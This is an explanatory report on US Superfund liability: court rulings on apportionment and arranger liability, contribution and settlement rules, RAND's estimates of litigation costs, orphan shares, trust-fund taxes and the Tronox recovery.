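*Burlington Northern* showed how roughly harm can be divided. Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals, opened in Arvin, California, in 1960 on 3.8 acres of its own land. In 1975 it expanded onto an adjoining 0.9 acres rented from two railroads. Chemicals spilled during deliveries, leaked from faulty equipment and ran off when workers rinsed tanks and trucks. The yard sloped towards a pond and a sump that had no lining until 1979, so the chemicals seeped into the groundwater.

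Brown & Bryant was insolvent by 1989. EPA ordered the railroads to do part of the cleanup, which cost them more than $3 million. EPA and California had spent more than $8 million by 1998, and they sued the railroads as landowners and Shell as a supplier of the chemicals.

The trial judge found that the contamination was a single harm but that there was a reasonable way to divide it. He based the railroads' share on three figures:

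- **Land:** the railroads' parcel made up 19% of the site.
- **Time:** Brown & Bryant rented the parcel for 13 years, or 45% of the time it operated in Arvin.
- **Chemicals:** only two of the three main chemicals had spilled on the parcel in amounts that required cleanup, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination.

The judge multiplied them (0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.056) and rounded the result up to 6%. He then allowed for an error of up to 50%, which raised the figure to 9% (6% × 1.5).

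The Ninth Circuit thought the evidence was too weak and held the railroads jointly and severally liable for everything. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the 9% figure by eight votes to one. It accepted that the two-thirds figure had less support than the others but found the error harmless, because the 50% margin of error cancelled it out (2/3 × 1.5 = 1). Land and time alone give 0.19 × 0.45 = 8.6%, which also rounds to 9%.

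The judge also found that activities on Brown & Bryant's own land had released at least ten times as much contamination as those on the railroads' parcel. That supports the result, because it would make the parcel's share at most one-eleventh, or about 9%.

The government raised a weakness in this method, which is that multiplying land by time measures a share of the pollution, and that may differ from the share of the cleanup cost. If a tenth of the chemicals would have required nearly the same wells and pumps, cleaning up the railroads' pollution alone might have cost far more than 9% of the bill. The trial judge made no finding on that cost. Neither side had helped him, since the railroads denied all responsibility and the government refused to consider a division. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, would have sent the case back so that the government could respond to a calculation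 the judge had devised on his own.

On a bill of $8 million, the railroads' share comes to $720,000 instead of the whole amount. The government had to absorb the bankrupt distributor's share (CCBJ, *US Supreme Court Issues Important Decision Regarding Superfund Apportionment*). Evans, writing soon after the Supreme Court's decision, expected it to make cleanup costs harder to recover. But defendants still have to prove there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, and many fail. In 2013, for instance, the Fourth Circuit refused to divide the harm at a former fertiliser plant in Charleston.

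### Why Shell paid nothing

Shell sold Brown & Bryant a pesticide called D-D. From the mid-1960s it required distributors to store D-D in bulk tanks instead of drums, even though the chemical corroded the tanks. Some spilled at every delivery, and Shell knew spills were common. The trial judge held Shell liable as an arranger and set its share at 6%, based on estimates of the amounts spilled. The Ninth Circuit held Shell liable for the whole bill, reasoning that a company can arrange for disposal without intending it if spills are a foreseeable by-product of the sale.

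The Supreme Court disagreed. In ordinary English, to "arrange" for something is to act with that purpose. A company that pays somebody to take away used solvent is clearly an arranger, but one that sells a useful new product does not become an arranger merely because the buyer later dumps it without the seller's knowledge. Many transactions fall between these two, and courts have to examine their facts. Knowing that a product will spill may be evidence that the seller intended to dispose of it, but knowledge alone is not enough. Shell had given distributors safety manuals and offered discounts to those that improved their equipment, which suggested that it wanted fewer spills.

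Ginsburg thought Shell had done more than know about the spills. It had switched to bulk deliveries because they were cheaper and had specified the equipment for transferring the pesticide. She also objected to the weight the majority gave to the delivery terms, under which Brown & Bryant took charge of the D-D when the truck arrived. A supplier can easily write such terms in its own favor.

A supplier that keeps ownership of its material is in a weaker position. EPA's *Orphan Share Superfund Reform Questions and Answers* (2001) describes a 1989 case against pesticide makers that sent ingredients to another company for processing. The government said that the makers owned the ingredients throughout and that the processing itself generated waste. The Eighth Circuit allowed the government to proceed with its claim that the makers were arrangers.

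### Recovering money from the other parties

Congress wrote a right to contribution into the Act in 1986 and told courts to divide costs using whatever "equitable factors" they consider appropriate. Many judges begin with six factors that Al Gore, then a congressman, proposed in 1980 but that Congress left out of the law. They consider:

- whether a party can distinguish its waste from the others'
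- how much waste it contributed
- how toxic the waste was
- how closely the party was involved in producing, moving or disposing of it
- how much care it took
- how far it cooperated with the government

Care therefore matters in contribution, even though it is no defence against the government. A careful company may owe EPA the full bill and then recover most of it from a careless one. The Supreme Court said in *Burlington Northern* that fairness plays no part in apportionment, where a defendant must show how much of the harm is its own. If the defendant succeeds, the government can collect less from it, whereas contribution only changes how the companies split the bill among themselves.

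Contribution can also come much later. In the Bluff Road case, the trial court postponed the generators' contribution claims until after it had ruled for the government. The generators asked the Supreme Court to review the issue, the U.S. Department of Justice opposed them, and the Court declined to hear the case. A company in this position has to pay for the cleanup first and pursue the others for their shares afterwards.

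EPA's *Incentives for Negotiating Superfund Settlements* lists the benefits of settling with the government, which include protection from other parties' contribution claims and limits on what the government can demand later. A settlement reduces the other parties' liability only by the amount paid, even if that is less than the settling company's fair share.

Suppose a cleanup costs $10 million, and the fair shares are 50% for a chemical plant, 30% for a paint maker and 20% for a waste hauler. The hauler settles early for $1 million, half its share. The government can collect the other $9 million from either of the remaining companies. If the plant pays, it can seek contribution from the paint maker but not from the hauler. If the two split the $9 million 50 to 30, the plant pays $5.625 million and the paint maker pays $3.375 million. Together they pay $1 million more than their fair shares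 because of the hauler's discount, which gives every company a reason not to be the last to settle. A company that settles can also seek contribution from those that haven't.

Courts have more flexibility when companies settle with each other. If the plant had paid for the cleanup and settled with the hauler for $1 million, a court could divide the remaining $9 million as before. Or it could charge the paint maker 30% of the original bill, or $3 million, and leave the plant to absorb the shortfall from its low settlement with the hauler. Judge Ikuta (2015) held for the Ninth Circuit in *AmeriPride Serv. v. Texas Eastern Overseas* that trial courts may choose whichever method is fairer in the circumstances.

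Protection covers only the "matters addressed" in a settlement, so its wording is important. In *Akzo Coatings, Inc. v. Aigner Corp.*, a company had done emergency work at an Indiana site before others settled with the government over the long-term cleanup. The Seventh Circuit held in 1994 that the settlement did not cover most of the emergency work, so the company could seek contribution for it. EPA later issued guidance to its lawyers on defining the matters a settlement covers.

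Companies also have to work out which kind of claim they have, because the deadlines differ. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that a company nobody has sued cannot use the Act's main contribution provision. This risked penalising firms that cleaned up voluntarily, but in 2007 the Court let them sue for their cleanup costs under the original liability section.

This difference decided Guam's case. Both Guam and the United States had disposed of hazardous substances at the island's Ordot Dump, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Clarifies Scope of CERCLA Contribution Claims* (2021). Guam settled pollution claims under the Clean Water Act, closed the dump and, 13 years after the settlement, sued the United States for a share of the cost. A contribution claim based on a settlement expires after three years. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that only a settlement resolving Superfund liability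 creates such a claim, so the deadline did not apply and Guam could sue for its cleanup costs. In *What's the Guy's Name on Second ... I Don't Know*, McCrory, Jean-Pierre and colleagues (2025) argue that the settlement rules are still confusing after this decision, and that people living near contaminated sites wait while the parties dispute the rules.

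## What Superfund's disputes over liability cost

A company facing a Superfund bill can dispute whether it is liable, how large its share should be, which other companies should pay, whether EPA chose a sensible cleanup, and whether its insurer has to cover the cost. Economists call the money spent on these disputes transaction costs, to distinguish it from money spent on cleanup. By the early 1990s, critics feared that Superfund was producing more litigation than cleanup, but there was little evidence either way. The most detailed measurements come from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation.

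### What 108 firms spent

In *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (1993), Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt reported what 108 firms had spent between 1981 and 1991. They drew the 18 sites at random from 46 in seven states where they expected companies to have spent substantial sums. They left out federal facilities, cleanups costing less than $2 million, and sites where EPA had not yet chosen a cleanup or where only the government was paying. All the firms had annual revenues below $20 billion because RAND had already studied larger ones.

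The survey counted a cost as a transaction cost if its purpose was to settle who should pay. This covered lawyers, staff time spent negotiating, searches for other liable companies, and technical studies meant to contest EPA's plan. Site studies and cleanup work with government approval counted as cleanup costs, as did payments to the government, although EPA spent about 15% of its Superfund budget on enforcement.

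The firms had spent $134.1 million, of which $27.7 million, or 21%, went to transaction costs. But the survey deliberately included many of the firms that had sent the most waste, and those firms spent a smaller share on disputes. Dixon and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate spending by the thousands of other private parties at the same sites. They put the total at $583 million and the transaction-cost share at 32%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 44%. They warned that the interval was uncertain because their method assumed that spending by firms at the same site was independent, which may not be true.

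Only 47% of the eligible firms took part. Some joined out of frustration with Superfund, which may have raised the estimate, while others refused because of ongoing, bitter lawsuits, which may have lowered it. RAND's earlier study gives the estimate some support, since it found a share of 19% for five very large companies at 49 sites, close to the figures for the bigger firms in the 1993 survey.

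### Why small contributors fared worst

Firms with revenues below $100 million spent 60% of their Superfund spending on transaction costs. The share was 15% for firms with revenues between $100 million and $1 billion, and 19% for those with revenues between $1 billion and $20 billion.

A firm's share of the waste explained more of this gap than its size did. When Dixon and colleagues compared firms that were alike in other respects, waste share made a large difference and revenue made little. Bigger firms had usually sent more waste, and no firm in the sample with revenues below $100 million had contributed more than 20% of the waste at its site.

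| Firm's share of the site's waste | Average spending per firm | Share spent on transaction costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | $136,000 | 55% |
| More than 1%, up to 20% | $817,000 | 45% |
| More than 20% | $14.9 million | 13% |

This happens because part of the cost of a dispute is fixed. A company that sent five drums to a landfill still has to hire a lawyer, search its old records and find out what the other companies want from it. A company that sent half the waste does more of this work, but not in proportion to its cleanup bill. In the statistical model, when a firm's share of the waste rose from under 1% to over 20%, its cleanup spending in a given phase of the work rose 300-fold, from $48,000 to $14.4 million. Its transaction costs rose only 19-fold, from $19,000 to $365,000.

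Most of the companies that Superfund reached had contributed very little waste. In *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability*, Dixon (2000) looked at sites with usable waste records and found that 96% of the companies that generated waste there had each contributed 1% or less of the total. Nearly three-quarters had each contributed less than 0.01%. That last group accounted for 0.3% of cleanup costs when he divided them by waste volume, so exempting it would have cost Superfund $600 to $800 per company. Almost any legal advice would cost one of these companies more than its share of the cleanup.

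Some small contributors avoided large legal bills, however. Forty of the 108 firms in the 1993 survey had spent less than $1,000 each, and EPA's site managers told RAND that the smallest contributors often spent little or nothing.

### Early arguments and the final share

Companies did much of their arguing before the expensive work began. RAND estimated that transaction costs made up 51% of private spending between the discovery of a site and the start of the first full site study, 39% from then until cleanup work started, and 20% afterwards. These estimates are rough, and the 20% could be anywhere from 7% to 35%.

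This pattern suggested that the overall share would fall as more sites reached the construction stage. By 1991, construction was complete at only two of the 18, so Dixon and colleagues estimated the final share under three assumptions. It would be 27% if the share in each phase stayed the same, 25% if cleanups also ran 50% over budget, and 19% if nobody spent anything more on disputes after 1991. The share can fall even when spending on disputes rises. With the budget overrun, companies would spend more on disputes, and the share would fall only because cleanup costs had risen even more.

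### Insurers, and the claim that lawyers took 80%

Companies often asked their insurers to pay, usually under general liability policies. The insurers replied that these policies did not cover old waste sites. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) examined spending by insurers and very large industrial firms, including at sites outside the federal program. At the four insurers in the study, 88% of the money paid out on hazardous-waste claims between 1986 and 1989 went to transaction costs. These included the costs of coverage disputes with policyholders and of the policyholders' own legal defence.

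The figure was 69% for claims the insurers had closed. Open claims probably raise the average because insurers pay lawyers during a dispute but pay the policyholder only at the end, if at all.

Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, combined the results for companies and insurers and estimated that transaction costs made up 36% of the roughly $11.3 billion the private sector had spent at Superfund sites through 1991, or about $4.1 billion. He expected the share to fall to between 23% and 31% once the cleanups were finished.

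RAND's results contradict the popular claim that 80% of Superfund's money went to lawyers. The closest figure is for insurers, whose transaction costs were 88% of their spending. But transaction costs were 32% of companies' spending and 36% of spending by both groups combined, so insurers must have accounted for only about 7% of the total. Among the 108 firms, legal work made up 65% of transaction costs, or about 13% of everything the firms spent. Most of the rest of their transaction costs went to consultants and to staff who were not lawyers.

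High figures can also come from averaging firms instead of dollars, which gives a firm that spent $5,000 the same weight as one that spent $5 million. The National Paint and Coatings Association used this method in a 1991 survey of its members and reported an average transaction-cost share of 72%. In RAND's sample, the same method gives about 62% when firms that spent almost nothing are left out, compared with 21% when every dollar counts equally.

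These figures exclude the government's own costs. EPA had committed about $9.1 billion to Superfund by the end of 1991. If 15% of that went to enforcement, the combined share for companies, insurers and EPA would be about 27%. The estimate is rough because it counts companies' payments to EPA twice and treats all of EPA's other spending as cleanup.

The dollar total is less certain than the percentages. Van Cleve, a former Justice Department environmental official, estimated in *Would the Superfund Response Cost Allocation Procedures Considered by the 103d Congress* (1995) that transaction costs were about $2 billion through 1992, half of what Dixon's percentages imply. Van Cleve attributed 60% of these costs to insurers and cautioned that no definitive study existed.

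### Which disputes came from joint liability

Supporters of repealing or sharply limiting joint and several liability blamed it for these costs, while its defenders blamed EPA's management and the insurance fights. Van Cleve saw some evidence for both views.

In RAND's survey, the 108 firms spent $27.7 million on transaction costs, of which about $1.7 million, or 6%, went to disputes with their insurers. Another 2% went to technical studies that duplicated the government's work, usually to challenge its choice of cleanup or a firm's liability. The other 92% includes disputes with EPA over cleanup and liability, and disputes among companies over their shares. The survey doesn't separate these, so it doesn't show how much joint liability alone cost.

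Some of these disputes would exist under almost any system that makes companies pay. A company facing a $30 million cleanup has reason to argue for a $10 million one whether it is liable for the whole site or only for its own part. Insurance disputes arose largely because Superfund imposed liability for old waste, and companies turned to policies whose wording did not clearly address it.

Joint liability is more directly responsible for the cost of finding other companies and suing them. EPA could name a few large firms and leave them to track down the rest, and companies that paid for a cleanup then had to pursue those that hadn't. Poor waste records made this harder, as did the lack of a standard way to compare the costs of dealing with different types of waste. In RAND's sample, transaction costs were 11% of spending at sites with 15 or fewer parties, 28% at sites with 16 to 100, and 37%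 at sites with more than 100. The increase may come from dividing a bill among more companies, or from small contributors, which are more common at sites with many parties. When Dixon and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, the number of parties mattered in one of their statistical models but not in another.

Under several-only liability, the government would have needed to establish each company's share before collecting it, so much of the argument would have moved from lawsuits between companies to lawsuits between companies and EPA. Dixon expected a similar shift when he reviewed a 1994 reform bill, which Congress did not pass. The bill kept joint and several liability but would have had a neutral allocator propose each company's share. Dixon expected this step to reduce the cost of disputes among the companies and raise the cost of disputes between the companies and the government.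 He also expected the bill's insurance provisions to make coverage disputes less expensive.

EPA could have lowered some of these costs without a new law. Van Cleve pointed out that it already had the power to search thoroughly for liable companies, publish what it found, suggest each company's share and settle early with small contributors, but rarely used these powers. He noted that its approach served Congress's goals of fast cleanups and low costs for taxpayers, but it left the companies to pay for sorting out the rest.

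### Whether joint liability discourages settlement

Lawsuits cost less when the parties settle early, so the total cost depends partly on how joint liability affects settlement. In theory, joint liability can encourage or discourage settlement, depending on whether the government's chances of winning against different defendants are correlated.

Suppose the government sues two solvent, equally responsible companies over a $100 million cleanup and has a 50% chance of beating each. Under Superfund, a settlement with one reduces the other's liability only by the amount paid. This example ignores legal costs for now.

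If the case against each company depends on whether its own drums reached the site, the two outcomes may be independent. The government then expects to recover $75 million at trial, like the victim with the same odds in the earlier example, and each company expects to pay $37.5 million. If one settles for that amount, the government has a 50% chance of winning the remaining $62.5 million from the other, which is worth $31.25 million and brings its expected total to $68.75 million. Settling with one company gives up one of the government's two chances at the full amount, so it would rather go to trial unless settling saves enough in legal costs to cover the $6.25 million difference.

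If both cases depend on the same question, such as whether any hazardous substance escaped from the site, the government will beat both companies or neither. It now expects to recover $50 million at trial, $25 million from each company. If one company settles for $25 million, the other faces a $75 million claim with a 50% chance of losing, so it expects to pay $37.5 million. The government's expected total rises to $62.5 million. Because the company that doesn't settle expects to pay more than if both had gone to trial, each has a reason to settle before the other does.

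| | Government expects from trying both cases | Government expects if one company settles |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, independent outcomes | $75 million | $68.75 million |
| Joint and several, linked outcomes | $50 million | $62.5 million |
| Several-only, either case | $50 million | $50 million |

Under several-only liability, one company's settlement doesn't affect what the other owes. Compared with that rule, joint liability makes settlement harder when the trial outcomes for the two companies are independent and easier when they are linked.

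Kornhauser and Revesz developed this theory for two defendants. Chang and Sigman extended it to any number of defendants and tested it on data from Superfund litigation while Congress was considering restricting joint and several liability. They found that the rule did not discourage settlement and might have encouraged it. The data also supported the model's prediction about how links between trial outcomes affect settlement.

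The evidence is indirect, because joint and several liability was already the general rule in these cases and there was no matching set of Superfund cases under several-only liability. Still, the result fits how Superfund cases work. Liability is strict and many of the disputed facts concern the whole site, so the government's chances against different defendants are likely to be linked. Restricting joint liability might therefore have led to more trials.

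### Why litigation later fell

Superfund litigation declined sharply after the period RAND studied. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined almost 2,300 Superfund cases from 88 of the 94 federal district courts. GAO's *Superfund* (2009) reports that new cases fell from 214 in fiscal year 1994 to 111 in 2007. Suits by businesses, individuals and others outside the federal and state governments fell from 142 to 44, accounting for nearly all of the drop.

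The cases also became simpler. The average number of defendants fell from about 23 to 6. Defendants tried to bring in more parties in about 18% of cases in 1994, but in fewer than 5% by 2007. The federal government increasingly settled before filing suit and went to court mainly to have the settlement approved. Such cases rose from 51% to 77% of its new filings and typically took about three months, compared with nearly 16 months for the others.

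Part of the decline came from there being less to dispute. EPA added 1,244 sites to its priority list between 1983 and 1993 but only 320 between 1994 and 2007, and the number of sites where construction was not yet complete fell by about half. This makes it hard to tell how much of the decline came from better handling of disputes.

EPA had also changed its methods. In the mid-1990s it began settling early with small contributors more often, which spared them the fixed costs of a long dispute. It offered reduced settlements to companies that could not afford their full share, and it tried to pursue all the liable parties at a site instead of only a few large ones. The share of its enforcement actions that ended in agreement rose from 74% before the reforms began to 84% after most of them were in place. GAO did not measure the effect of any single reform.

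Court rulings also reduced litigation. By the 1990s, judges had resolved the main questions about liability, so companies had less reason to spend money testing them. Justice Department officials and private lawyers told GAO that companies often settled because they feared having to pay to clean up an entire site. Congress had exempted some groups by 2007, but most companies were still subject to joint and several liability. The number of new cases fell by almost half even though this rule, which critics blamed for the litigation, stayed in force.

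GAO could not say how much money this saved, because nobody had complete figures for companies' legal spending. EPA's own spending on litigation fell from more than $50 million in 1999 to $25 million in 2007. The case count also leaves out state courts, so it would exclude insurance disputes there. Some lawyers thought the decline might not last. The Supreme Court had just decided *Burlington Northern*, which gave companies a reason to resume trying to prove that the harm at a site was divisible.

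## Orphan shares and who paid them

When a liable company goes bankrupt, its part of the cleanup cost is called an orphan share. Under joint and several liability, that share falls first on the other liable parties at the site. EPA gives the example of a site with ten parties, one of them insolvent, where the orphan share is a tenth of the estimated cost. EPA can make the other nine pay it. If the cleanup costs $9 million and all ten are equally responsible, each of the nine pays $1 million instead of $900,000. If eight of the ten were insolvent, the remaining two would pay $4.5 million each, five times their own shares.

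### How a share becomes an orphan

EPA counts a share as an orphan only if it can identify the party responsible, that party is insolvent or defunct, and no solvent parent, successor or other affiliate may be liable in its place. A company is defunct if it has stopped operating and distributed its assets. EPA staff may also treat a company as defunct if they cannot find it after a proper search, which might include writing to its last known address and checking business databases.

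A share is an orphan if the party responsible for it can pay little or nothing without undue hardship. Bankruptcy does not automatically make a share an orphan, because some bankrupt companies pay their creditors in full. EPA's guidance says that a party able to pay $100 towards a $1 million share is an orphan, but one able to pay $250,000 may not be. If it is not, EPA does not count the missing $750,000 as an orphan share, and the other companies have to absorb it. They may get more relief when a company has nothing than when it can pay a quarter of its share.

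EPA leaves waste out of the orphan share if it cannot trace the waste to an identified party. According to a history from the EPA Alumni Association, some of the companies behind the early sites had no records of where their waste had gone decades before. Suppose records link 60% of the waste at a landfill to solvent companies and 10% to a bankrupt one, and nobody knows who sent the other 30%. The solvent companies face the whole bill, but EPA puts the orphan share at 10%, not 40%. EPA also leaves out the share of the scrap recyclers that Congress exempted in 1999, so that exemption can raise the bill for the companies that are still liable.

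### EPA's offer to companies that do the work

In October 1995, EPA announced that it would compensate some companies for part of the orphan share. Its *Interim Guidance on Orphan Share Compensation for Settlors of Remedial Design/Remedial Action* (1996) set out the terms. To qualify, a company or group of companies had to sign an agreement to carry out a long-term cleanup, or a less urgent removal of waste, at a site on EPA's priority list. The policy excluded federal facilities and sites where every liable party was an owner or operator. EPA wanted to use its limited resources at sites with many parties, where disputes cost the most.

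EPA does not pay these companies anything. It forgives some of what they owe for its own past work at the site and for supervising the rest of the cleanup. It normally offers the lowest of three amounts:

- the orphan share of the total cost under negotiation
- 25% of the cost of the future cleanup
- EPA's unreimbursed past costs plus its expected cost of supervision

Suppose a future cleanup will cost $20 million, EPA has already spent $2 million, and it expects to spend $1 million on supervision. Bankrupt companies are responsible for 30% of the $23 million total, or $6.9 million. A quarter of the cleanup cost is $5 million, and EPA's past and expected spending is $3 million. EPA offers the smallest of these three amounts, $3 million, so the solvent companies carry out the $20 million cleanup and owe EPA nothing. They still spend $3.9 million more than their own 70% share, which is $16.1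 million.

The offer can be much smaller if EPA has done little at the site. If EPA had only $500,000 of past and supervision costs to forgive, it would offer $500,000, however large the orphan share was. It could still contribute cash under a separate type of agreement. EPA kept cash out of the 1996 policy because Congress had provided no money for orphan shares, so any payment would have reduced the funds for cleanups. EPA also gave this shortage of money as its reason for the 25% limit.

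The policy left joint and several liability in place. A company that refused to settle got no relief, and EPA could still pursue it for the whole cost. In 1997, EPA allowed its regional offices to make similar offers when recovering money the agency had already spent. But a company that had turned down an earlier offer could not usually get another, and no company was supposed to get a better deal than it would have had by doing the cleanup. Otherwise, companies might have refused in the hope of paying less later.

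GAO's *Superfund Administrative Reforms* reports that EPA made 98 offers of money for orphan shares, worth $175.3 million, from fiscal year 1996 through 1999. By the end of December 1999, EPA had reached 47 agreements worth $88 million, an average of about $1.9 million each. EPA had asked Congress for $200 million a year for orphan shares from 1996 through 2000, so its offers over four years totaled less than it had requested for one. As of 2000, EPA and Congress had not agreed on a law to provide the money.

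Industry representatives told GAO that the policy could speed up settlements but that its limits could discourage them. Some complained that EPA treated companies as solvent when their only asset was the contaminated site. EPA replied that it could forgive more of its past costs for other reasons, and that it could not afford to do more for orphan shares without new funding. GAO pointed out that counting offers did not show whether the policy had reduced litigation. EPA still lists orphan-share compensation among its incentives to settle.

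It is unclear how much solvent companies have paid for other companies' waste. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports $52.5 billion in commitments obtained from responsible and third parties since 1980, but it does not separate what companies paid for their own waste from what they paid for orphan shares. In 2009, GAO recommended that EPA give Congress data on how many sites had solvent parties and how much the sites without them cost the government. EPA did not agree to do so.

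### The trust fund and its taxes

Some sites have no solvent party. The 1980 Act created a trust fund to pay for these cleanups, though Congress must approve most of the spending and the state must share the cost of long-term work. Three taxes on industry once supplied most of the money, according to the Congressional Research Service. They expired on December 31, 1995, and Congress later restored two of them.

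| Tax | Rate at the end of 1995 | Rate on its return |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil and imported petroleum products | 9.7 cents a barrel | 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation |
| Chemicals | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | $0.44 to $9.74 a ton |
| Corporate income above $2 million | 0.12% | Not restored |

The income tax applied to every corporation with income above the threshold, whether or not it used hazardous substances. A company with $102 million of taxable income paid $120,000.

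After the taxes expired, Congress relied increasingly on general revenue, which had been a small part of the fund. The Public Interest Network (2022), an advocacy group, calculated that annual appropriations fell from nearly $2.5 billion in 1999 to $1.2 billion in 2021, adjusted for inflation. The number of cleanup projects started each year fell from 91 to 14. Congress could have appropriated more, and EPA was also adding fewer sites to its priority list, so the loss of the taxes does not explain all of the decline.

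A shortage of money delayed some cleanups. EPA's *Superfund Annual Report FY2008* reports that ten projects ready for construction that year received no funding, while 16 others did. Just 17 sites received nearly 57% of the money for construction and later work. The Public Interest Network counted 37 construction projects that did not start in 2021 for lack of funds. When neither a company nor the government paid, people near a site lived with the contamination for longer.

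The infrastructure law of November 2021 restored the chemical tax from July 2022 until the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 restored the petroleum tax from January 2023 with no expiry date. Another law allowed EPA to spend the receipts without an annual appropriation from Congress. The infrastructure law also provided $3.5 billion of general revenue, which EPA used to clear its backlog of unfunded sites.

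The new taxes raised less than expected at first. Bogardus and Borst (2024) reported in *Superfund tax shortfall* that about $1.2 billion was available for fiscal year 2024, less than half the earlier estimate of $2.5 billion. Most of the shortfall came from the chemical tax, which raised $473 million instead of nearly $1.7 billion. A trade group for chemical distributors told them that its members were struggling with complicated, unfinished tax rules.

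Tax receipts have since grown. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) reports that the taxes raised $1.46 billion in fiscal year 2024 and about $1.61 billion in 2025, and forecasts $1.71 billion for 2026. The president's 2027 budget requests only $290 million in ordinary appropriations, and EPA intends to fund its long-term cleanup and enforcement programs entirely from the taxes. Oil and chemical companies, and their customers if prices rise, would then provide most of the public money for orphan sites. That funding depends on Congress keeping the taxes. Before the 2024 election, Republicans introduced bills to repeal both taxes, and the *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* would end the petroleum tax.

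EPA also had about $3.7 billion from past settlements at the end of fiscal year 2025. It holds the money in separate accounts, each reserved for the site that the settlement covered, so it can't freely spend the money on orphan sites. EPA can release what is left for use elsewhere only when the work at the original site is finished.

### How Kerr-McGee's old liabilities ended up in Tronox

A corporate restructuring can also create an orphan share. Kerr-McGee, an energy and chemical company, had contaminated sites across the country, including about 50 abandoned uranium mines in and near the Navajo Nation. It spun off a chemical company called Tronox and left it with billions of dollars in liabilities. A few months later, Anadarko Petroleum bought Kerr-McGee for $18 billion.

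Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. According to EPA's *Case Summary*, the Justice Department filed claims for cleanup costs at 18 named sites, including at least $335.5 million for a creosote site in Manville, New Jersey. In May 2009, Tronox sued Kerr-McGee and Anadarko for fraudulent transfer, a claim that lets creditors recover assets moved out of their reach. Tronox argued that the defendants had taken its valuable assets and left it with too little money to pay its debts. The federal government joined the lawsuit.

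Tronox settled with the government in 2011, before anyone knew whether the lawsuit would succeed. The settlement gave the contaminated sites $270 million in cash and 88% of whatever the lawsuit recovered after costs. The other 12% was for injury claims and some private environmental claims. The Manville site received about $3.4 million of the cash, roughly 1% of what EPA had claimed for it.

In December 2013, the bankruptcy court ruled against Kerr-McGee and the other defendants and put the damages between $5.2 billion and $14.2 billion. They settled the following April, and in January 2015 Anadarko paid $5.15 billion plus interest. Before interest and costs, the 88% for contaminated sites came to about $4.5 billion. The Manville site's share was about $250 million, and the uranium mines' share was about $900 million, compared with the $12 million in cash they had received in 2011. The money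 is still paying for work at the mines, where EPA spent or committed $28.3 million in fiscal year 2025.

EPA calls this the largest recovery for environmental cleanup in history. Without it, any other liable companies or federal, state and tribal governments would have had to bear the cost. If companies could reliably escape their liabilities this way, they would have the same weak incentive to take care as the judgment-proof firms in Shavell's model.

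Tronox was an unusually good case for the government because a wealthy company had bought the business that kept the assets. Even so, the money arrived six years after the bankruptcy. Recovery is harder when a company closed long ago and distributed its assets to many shareholders. EPA tells its staff that they may need to examine closely any assets a company distributed within a year of when the agency's claim arose. If the company closed before EPA had a claim, the agency would probably have no further interest in those assets.

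### Whether solvent companies should pay

Orphan shares are the hardest part of Superfund to defend to a company that has to pay them. A company that handled its waste carefully and stayed in business may have to pay the share of a competitor that cut corners and went bankrupt. It may never have dealt with that competitor or been able to control what the competitor dumped. It also cannot expect to recover much from a bankrupt company through contribution.

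EPA's main defense of joint and several liability, in its 1996 guidance, is that it puts the cost on those who contributed to the contamination instead of "the tax-paying public". A solvent company at least has some connection to the site, unlike a taxpayer in another state. People living nearby usually have the weakest reason of all to pay, and they are left living with the contamination if nobody cleans it up.

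This reply is stronger for a company that sent half the waste than for one that sent a few drums. A small contributor's connection to the site might justify charging it more than a taxpayer, but does not explain why the company should pay many times its own share. EPA accepted part of this point in its 1997 policy, which said relief may be fairer when a company's share is small compared with the orphan share.

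Taxes on industry spread the cost more widely. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters describe them as insurance for the public against polluters that go bankrupt. Opponents object that the taxes also fall on companies that never contaminated anything, and that the actual polluters already pay for most cleanups. This objection applies especially to the petroleum tax, because Superfund generally does not cover spills of petroleum alone. But an oil company can predict a tax of 16.4 cents a barrel and include it in its prices, which a company can't do with an unexpected bill for a bankrupt neighbor's waste from the 1960s.

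The $200 million a year that EPA requested would have moved more of the orphan shares from solvent companies to public funds. Without that money, relief for solvent companies competes for funding with cleanups at sites where nobody can pay. The costs EPA recovers from companies go back into the trust fund and can pay for work at those sites, so when EPA forgives costs, less money is left for that work.

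## Whether Superfund liability made firms more careful

Superfund's supporters expected it to prevent new contamination as well as pay to clean up the old. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) quotes Senator Stafford's view that Superfund's liability rules would "induce the highest standard of care".

A law passed in 1980 could make a company pay to clean up waste from 1965, but it could not change how the company had disposed of that waste. Liability can deter companies only through the consequences they expect from the waste they handle now.

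Superfund also covers waste produced after 1980, so a company that chooses a cheap, leaky landfill today may have to pay for it later. Another argument is that retroactive liability itself deters. A company that has seen Congress charge others for dumping that was legal at the time may suspect that a future Congress will do the same for chemicals that are unregulated today, and may handle them more carefully.

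Suppose a company could spend an extra $1 million now on safe disposal of an unregulated chemical and so prevent a $20 million cleanup in 30 years. At 5% interest, $20 million in 30 years is worth about $4.6 million today. If the company thinks there is a 25% chance that a future law will make it pay for the cleanup, safe disposal saves it about $1.2 million on average, so it spends the money. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it doesn't spend the money, because the average saving is only about $0.9 million.

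Liability may not make companies more careful if they don't expect to pay for the harm they cause. They cannot take precautions against a danger they don't know about. A company may also expect to close or move its assets before it has to pay.

Insurers had a different objection, which also applied to strict liability for new waste. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) cites a 1987 GAO report in which insurers said strict liability undermined the incentive to be careful, because a company's liability did not depend on how much care it took. Industry representatives, however, told GAO that the liability standards had made companies more careful.

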